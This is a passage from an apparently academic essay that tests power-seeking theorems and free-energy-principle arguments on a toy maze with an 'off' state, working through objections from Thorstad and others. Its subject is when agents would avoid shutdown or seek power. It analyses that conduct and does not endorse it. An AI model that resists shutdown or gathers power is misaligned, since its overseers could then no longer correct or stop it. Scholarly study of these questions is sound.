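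The apparent contradiction with Tarsney on survival comes mostly from the assumption about idleness. If a living agent can't reproduce what would have happened without it, survival is useful mainly for the later choices it allows, and Gallow also finds a bias towards options that allow later choices. In the maze, only going to the junction offers a further choice, so Gallow's analysis and the theorems both imply a bias towards the junction over off.

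### Dreamland and random goals

The philosopher David Thorstad raises three further objections in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), where he examines whether the theorems support the fear that AI systems will disempower humanity. His first objection is that the theorems shift the premise, because avoiding shutdown is different from taking control of the world. An agent has a lot of POWER if it is in a good position to achieve its goals, and those goals might be to save the whales or drink green tea.

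The best response is to concede this. Turner and colleagues only conjecture that optimal agents tend to gather resources at the expense of others, and they say their results don't prove that superintelligent AI will seek power. Power needn't come at anyone else's expense either. In Tarsney's example, friends are ordering a pizza and each would accept whatever toppings another suggested, so each has absolute power over the order. People compete for power only when they want different things and won't give way.

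The second objection is that a simple change to the environment can reverse the result. Thorstad replaces the off state with *Dreamland*, a large network of states that the agent can move around in freely but never leave. Each state is a harmless mental activity, such as counting sheep. If Dreamland is big enough, the plans available there include copies of those available in the rest of the environment, so the theorem implies that most reward functions favour going there.

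Suppose we replace the maze's off state with Dreamland, a set of nine dream states, and allow the agent to remain in any of them. Counting the three rooms, there are now 12 states where the agent could settle, and the best of them is in Dreamland for 9/12 of reward functions. As γ approaches 1, the optimal choice is therefore Dreamland for three-quarters of reward functions and the junction for only a quarter, although the three rooms haven't changed.

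Thorstad thinks this leaves the theorems' defenders with two bad options. If they accept that most agents would enter Dreamland, there is an easy way to stop agents from resisting shutdown. If they reply that a sensible agent would see that the dream states are much the same, they give up the kind of counting that made the off state look unattractive.

One possible solution is to count the differences an agent might care about rather than the states. Turner and Tadepalli do this in part of their discussion of *Montezuma's Revenge*. They assign a reward to each kind of item the player carries, such as a key or a sword, instead of to each possible screen, and then shuffle those rewards. Two screens with the same items are therefore worth the same. If the nine dream states are alike in every way that could matter to the agent, they share a single reward, and the junction is again optimal for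 three-quarters of reward functions.

But this answer requires knowing what the agent's goals could be about. If the three rooms were also alike in every way that mattered, there would be only two rewards to compare, and a patient agent would choose off half the time. We can't tell from the shape of the maze which count is right.

Thorstad's third and most damaging objection is that the goals an agent would have if its values were rearranged don't affect what it does. An agent that assigns 3 to being off and no more than 2 to anything else will switch itself off. Most rearrangements of its values would make it avoid being off, but it acts on the values it has. Thorstad gives the example of his own preference for helping an old lady across the street over robbing her. Swapping those two values would make him a robber, but it doesn't follow that he came close to being one.

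Defenders can answer that the theorems describe what to expect when we know nothing about an agent's goals, which is sometimes our situation. In CoinRun, for example, the training was consistent with two goals, and the agent learned the one its designers hadn't intended. This supports Krakovna and Kramar's point that training may not settle what an agent wants in unfamiliar situations, but not their further assumption that every goal consistent with the training is equally likely. Thorstad criticised this kind of assumption in *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (2024), on the grounds that we want to know what will happen given the choices designers actually make.

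How close an agent's goals are to a random draw therefore depends on where they came from, and a theorem about permutations can't determine that. This is also true of evolved goals. Perhaps most permutations of a sea squirt's preferences would keep it swimming and preserve its options, but natural selection produced an animal that attaches itself permanently to one spot.

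## The same maze given to an agent that minimises free energy

One proposal from the AI alignment community equates instrumental convergence with minimising expected free energy. Active inference doesn't specify how far ahead an agent plans. The proposal treats the agent's whole life as the natural planning period, and an AI system's life might have no end. Over an endless life, expected free energy adds up to infinity, but an agent can still reduce it by learning to plan further ahead and to carry out its plans more reliably. Instrumental convergence predicts that agents will pursue these kinds of means.

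The proposal leaves open whether advanced AI systems have to be active inference agents, and whether training could penalise them for becoming so. According to the proposal, goals such as survival and reproduction don't appear in the equations. Evolution shapes these goals, and they appear only in an agent's preferences. If so, whether such an agent avoids being switched off should depend on its preferences, and the maze with an off state is a convenient way to test this.

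### Preferences that a designer supplies

*Free Energy Principle*, a wiki entry for alignment researchers by Leventov and plex, treats active inference both as an explanation of existing agents and as a way to design new ones. The designed agent is the simpler case because someone has written down its prior preferences.

At the fork in the maze, the agent again chooses between the off state and the junction that leads to the three rooms. Suppose each move has only one possible result and the agent always knows where it is, so the ambiguity is zero. The agent then predicts a single state at each step, and the risk is that state's surprisal, −ln C(s), where C(s) is the prior preference for state s. The agent adds up the surprisals along each plan and follows the plan with the lowest total.

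Suppose the agent's preferences are 0.4 for being off, 0.3, 0.15 and 0.05 for the three rooms, and 0.05 each for the fork and the junction. Being off adds 0.92 nats of free energy per step and the best room adds 1.20, so the agent switches itself off, however far ahead it plans. If we swap the preferences for off and the best room, the room adds 0.29 nats less per step than being off. But passing through the junction adds 3.00 nats, so the agent goes to the room only if it plans at least eight steps ahead, and otherwise still switches itself off.

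The infinite total in the proposal isn't a problem here, because the average per step still shows which plan is better. But the agent has no reason to keep improving its foresight in this maze, because looking more than eight steps ahead doesn't change what it does.

If we count all 24 possible rankings of the off state and the three rooms equally, an agent with enough foresight avoids the off state in three-quarters of them, as a patient reward maximiser does. This fraction doesn't depend on minimising free energy, because any rule that picks the agent's favourite end state would produce it.

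### When the agent matches a reward maximiser

Active inference has "no native reward or utility functions", as *Possible Principles for Aligned Structure Learning Agents* (2024) points out, so theorems about rewards don't apply to it directly. Da Costa, Sajid and colleagues (2020), in *Reward Maximisation through Discrete Active Inference*, translate rewards into preferences by making the preference for a state proportional to e^(βR), where R is the state's reward and β measures how strongly the agent favours better states. Suppose the best room has a reward of 4, off has 3, and the other rooms have 2 and 1. With β = 1, the preferences among these four states are 0.64, 0.24, 0.09 and 0.03. With β = 5, the preference for the best room rises above 0.99.

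Da Costa and colleagues prove that, as β grows without limit, the plan with the least expected free energy also has the highest expected reward. The proof assumes that the agent knows how its actions affect the world, infers any hidden states exactly, and plans over a finite number of steps. If several plans tie on reward and the agent can observe everything, it takes the one whose future states are most uncertain. They describe this as keeping options open, but, as with the roulette wheel, more uncertainty doesn't mean more control. In the maze, the result of every plan is certain, so this tie-break doesn't favour the junction over off.

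Evaluating a single plan may also be a mistake, because an agent can often learn more before it chooses. Suppose someone shuffles the three rooms while the agent walks to the junction, and on arrival it can see which door leads where. One room is worth 1 and the others 0, while being switched off and being at the junction are each worth 0.5 per step. Over two steps, switching off is worth 1 in total. If the agent has to pick a door in advance, going to the junction is worth 0.5 + 1/3 = 0.83 on average, so it switches itself off. If it accounts for seeing the doors before it chooses, going to the junction is worth 0.5 + 1 = 1.5, so it goes there.

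The standard version of active inference compares plans fixed in advance. Da Costa and colleagues show that this version is guaranteed to maximise reward only when it plans one step ahead, even with extremely sharp preferences. A recursive version called sophisticated inference works backwards from the last step and maximises reward over any finite number of steps.

The standard version can also send an agent to the junction because more plans begin with that move, largely regardless of what the agent prefers. It gives each plan a weight of e^(−G), where G is the plan's expected free energy, then adds up the weights of all the plans that begin with the same move. Suppose that only the final state matters, and that off and the three rooms have preferences of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 in some order. Each plan's weight is then the preference for the state where it ends. The three plans through the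 junction have a combined weight of at least 0.6, so the agent goes there in all 24 orders, even when it prefers off to any of the rooms.

This apparent built-in preference for power depends on how we count the plans of an agent that is off. If it can still press three buttons that do nothing, the weight of being off triples, and the agent switches itself off in 12 of the 24 orders. The recursive version switches itself off in six orders, with or without the buttons. In the unshuffled maze, the standard version does the same once β is large enough, because the best plan's weight then far exceeds the weights of all the others.

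A recursive agent with very sharp preferences therefore meets the main condition in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, that the agent maximises reward in an environment it knows. The result for end states also requires patience, which a long enough planning horizon provides in this maze. But we still have to count the rearrangements of the agent's rewards, and we can't infer how likely each one is from how the agent chooses.

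### Why uncertainty can make being off attractive

So far the agent has always known what it would observe. If each room has a screen that turns black or white at random at every step, the agent can't learn to predict the screen, so each step in a room has an ambiguity of 0.69 nats. Being off has no ambiguity if the agent observes nothing new while it is off. With a preference of 0.3 for the best room and 0.2 for off, the room scores 1.90 per step and off scores 1.61. The agent chooses the option with the lower score, so it switches itself off even though it prefers the room.

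In general, the agent will go to a room with b bits of this kind of noise only if it prefers the room more than 2ᵇ times as much as being off, which for three bits means more than eight times as much. In *Active Inference as a Model of Agency*, Da Costa, Zhao and colleagues (2024) compare the pull towards clear observations to the streetlight effect, in which someone who has lost their keys at night looks first under the streetlight, where they can see clearly. Being off is an extreme case because it leaves the agent with nothing to be uncertain about.

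A designer can prevent this by making the off state unattractive enough, but has to choose how unattractive. For the food grid, Mylonas and Moreno-Bote calculate that their penalty of 100 nats for dying corresponds to a preference of 0.37 for the starved state, far above the one in a million they used elsewhere in the model. Making β very large also works, because the gap between the preferences grows while the noise stays the same.

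*Active Inference as a Model of Agency* also argues that active inference agents, unlike reward maximisers, are cautious and avoid gambles that could end very badly. In the maze, this caution could favour being off. Suppose the junction leads at random to a room with a preference of 0.59 or one with a preference of 0.01, and off has a preference of 0.2. The average preference for the two rooms is 0.30, but the gamble's risk is 1.87 nats, against 1.61 for off, so the agent switches itself off. However, a reward maximiser would do the same if its rewards were the logarithms of these preferences, as in the translation above with β = 1. The caution therefore comes from how we convert preferences into rewards and isn't specific to agents that minimise free energy.

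### Preferences taken from what a system does

The free energy principle is supposed to apply to things nobody designed, so it defines a system's preferences by the states the system tends to occupy, as described by its steady-state density.

Friston and colleagues consider systems that come to occupy the same set of characteristic states wherever they start. The original maze does not have the right kind of steady-state density, because an agent in one of the permanent rooms never reaches the others. We therefore change the maze by giving the agent a 1% chance of returning to the fork at each step in a room or the off state.

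An active organism that switches itself off on 1% of its visits to the fork will spend about 1% of its time off. Being off then has a surprisal of 4.62 nats, compared with 1.13 for each room if the organism visits the rooms equally often. By this measure, it strongly prefers the rooms. A system that switches itself off on 90% of its visits spends 89% of its time off, so being off has a surprisal of 0.12 nats and each room has 3.41. This system prefers being off, as a bacterial spore would prefer dormancy. Both systems persist and fit the principle equally well.

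The density can also mislead us about what a system seeks. Only the system's choices are evidence of that, but the density depends on both its choices and how long it gets stuck in each state. Suppose the agent picks each of the four end states a quarter of the time, but the off state is hard to leave, with a 0.1% chance of returning to the fork at each step. A stay in a room lasts 100 steps on average and a stay in the off state lasts 1,000, so the agent is off 77% of the time. If we took that density as the preferences of a new agent built to minimise expected free energy, the new agent would switch itself off at every opportunity, whereas the original did so only a quarter of the time.

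*Active Inference as a Model of Agency* avoids this problem by using the probabilities of whole paths. It assumes that what happens in the environment completely determines what the agent does, and treats the system's own probabilities for the future as its preferences. The probability of a course of action is then e^(−G), where G is its expected free energy, so courses of action with lower expected free energy are more likely.

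In the original maze, each plan ends in a different permanent state. If an agent chooses off in a quarter of its runs, the probability of ending up off is 0.25, and the expected free energy of that choice is −ln 0.25 = 1.39 nats. Putting this into e^(−G) returns the original 0.25. For an agent that chose off 99% of the time, the same calculation would return 0.99. This is why the framework can be universal, as Da Costa, Zhao and colleagues claim it is, and also why we can't use it to predict whether an agent will avoid being off.

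Preferences of this kind can't vary as freely as the counting argument requires. The theorem in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* counts a rearrangement only if it is among the values the decision-maker could have. When a designer supplies the preferences, those might include all 24 orders. But if we swap the probabilities of resting and hunting in a fox's steady-state density, we describe a different animal, which might not be able to live. If we allow only the densities of active organisms, off never comes first and we have assumed the conclusion, whereas off always comes first if we allow only those of systems usually at rest.

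### How the two arguments differ

The two arguments can agree about a particular agent in the maze, but they rest on different assumptions and their conclusions are about different things.

| Point of comparison | Argument from the free energy principle | Power-seeking theorems |
|---|---|---|
| Goals | Preferences match the states or paths the system already tends towards | Rewards can be anything, and every rearrangement counts equally |
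| Survival | A premise, since the system exists by assumption | A result, for most rearrangements in suitable environments |
| Subject | One system with its own probabilities | A share of possible agents, with no verdict on any one of them |
| Meaning of "most" | Undefined | A majority of the rearrangements of a reward function |

The difference over survival is easy to miss because selection can make a premise look like a result. Imagine 1,000 agents in separate copies of the original maze, each randomly assigned one of the 24 orders of preference. If they all have enough foresight, about 250 switch themselves off and 750 enter rooms. If being off means destruction, only the agents that avoided it still exist. Someone who examined only these survivors might conclude that persisting things always avoid being off, even though chance assigned the preferences and destruction only removed the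 agents that ranked being off first. The survivors haven't accumulated power either, since each is in a room it can never leave.

If being off means dormancy instead, all 1,000 agents persist and a quarter of them are off. This change in how we define persistence lowers the share of persisting systems that avoided the off state from 100% to 75%, even though the agents behave the same way.

A claim about *most* persisting systems also needs a way of counting them. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* states its count explicitly, and acknowledges that some rearrangements may be more likely than others in practice, since designers usually try to specify good rewards. There is no equally obvious count for persisting systems. If a patch of soil contains a million dormant spores and one fox, nearly all the organisms are at rest, but only half of the kinds are. Weighting each thing by its mass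 or by how long it lasts would make stones count heavily.

Counting possible steady-state densities doesn't solve this, because there are infinitely many and no single neutral way to spread probability over them. We got a definite fraction in the maze only by treating the off state and the three rooms as interchangeable. Someone could choose a measure under which most persisting systems seek power, but they would then have to show that actual organisms and machines are distributed that way, which doesn't follow from the free energy principle.
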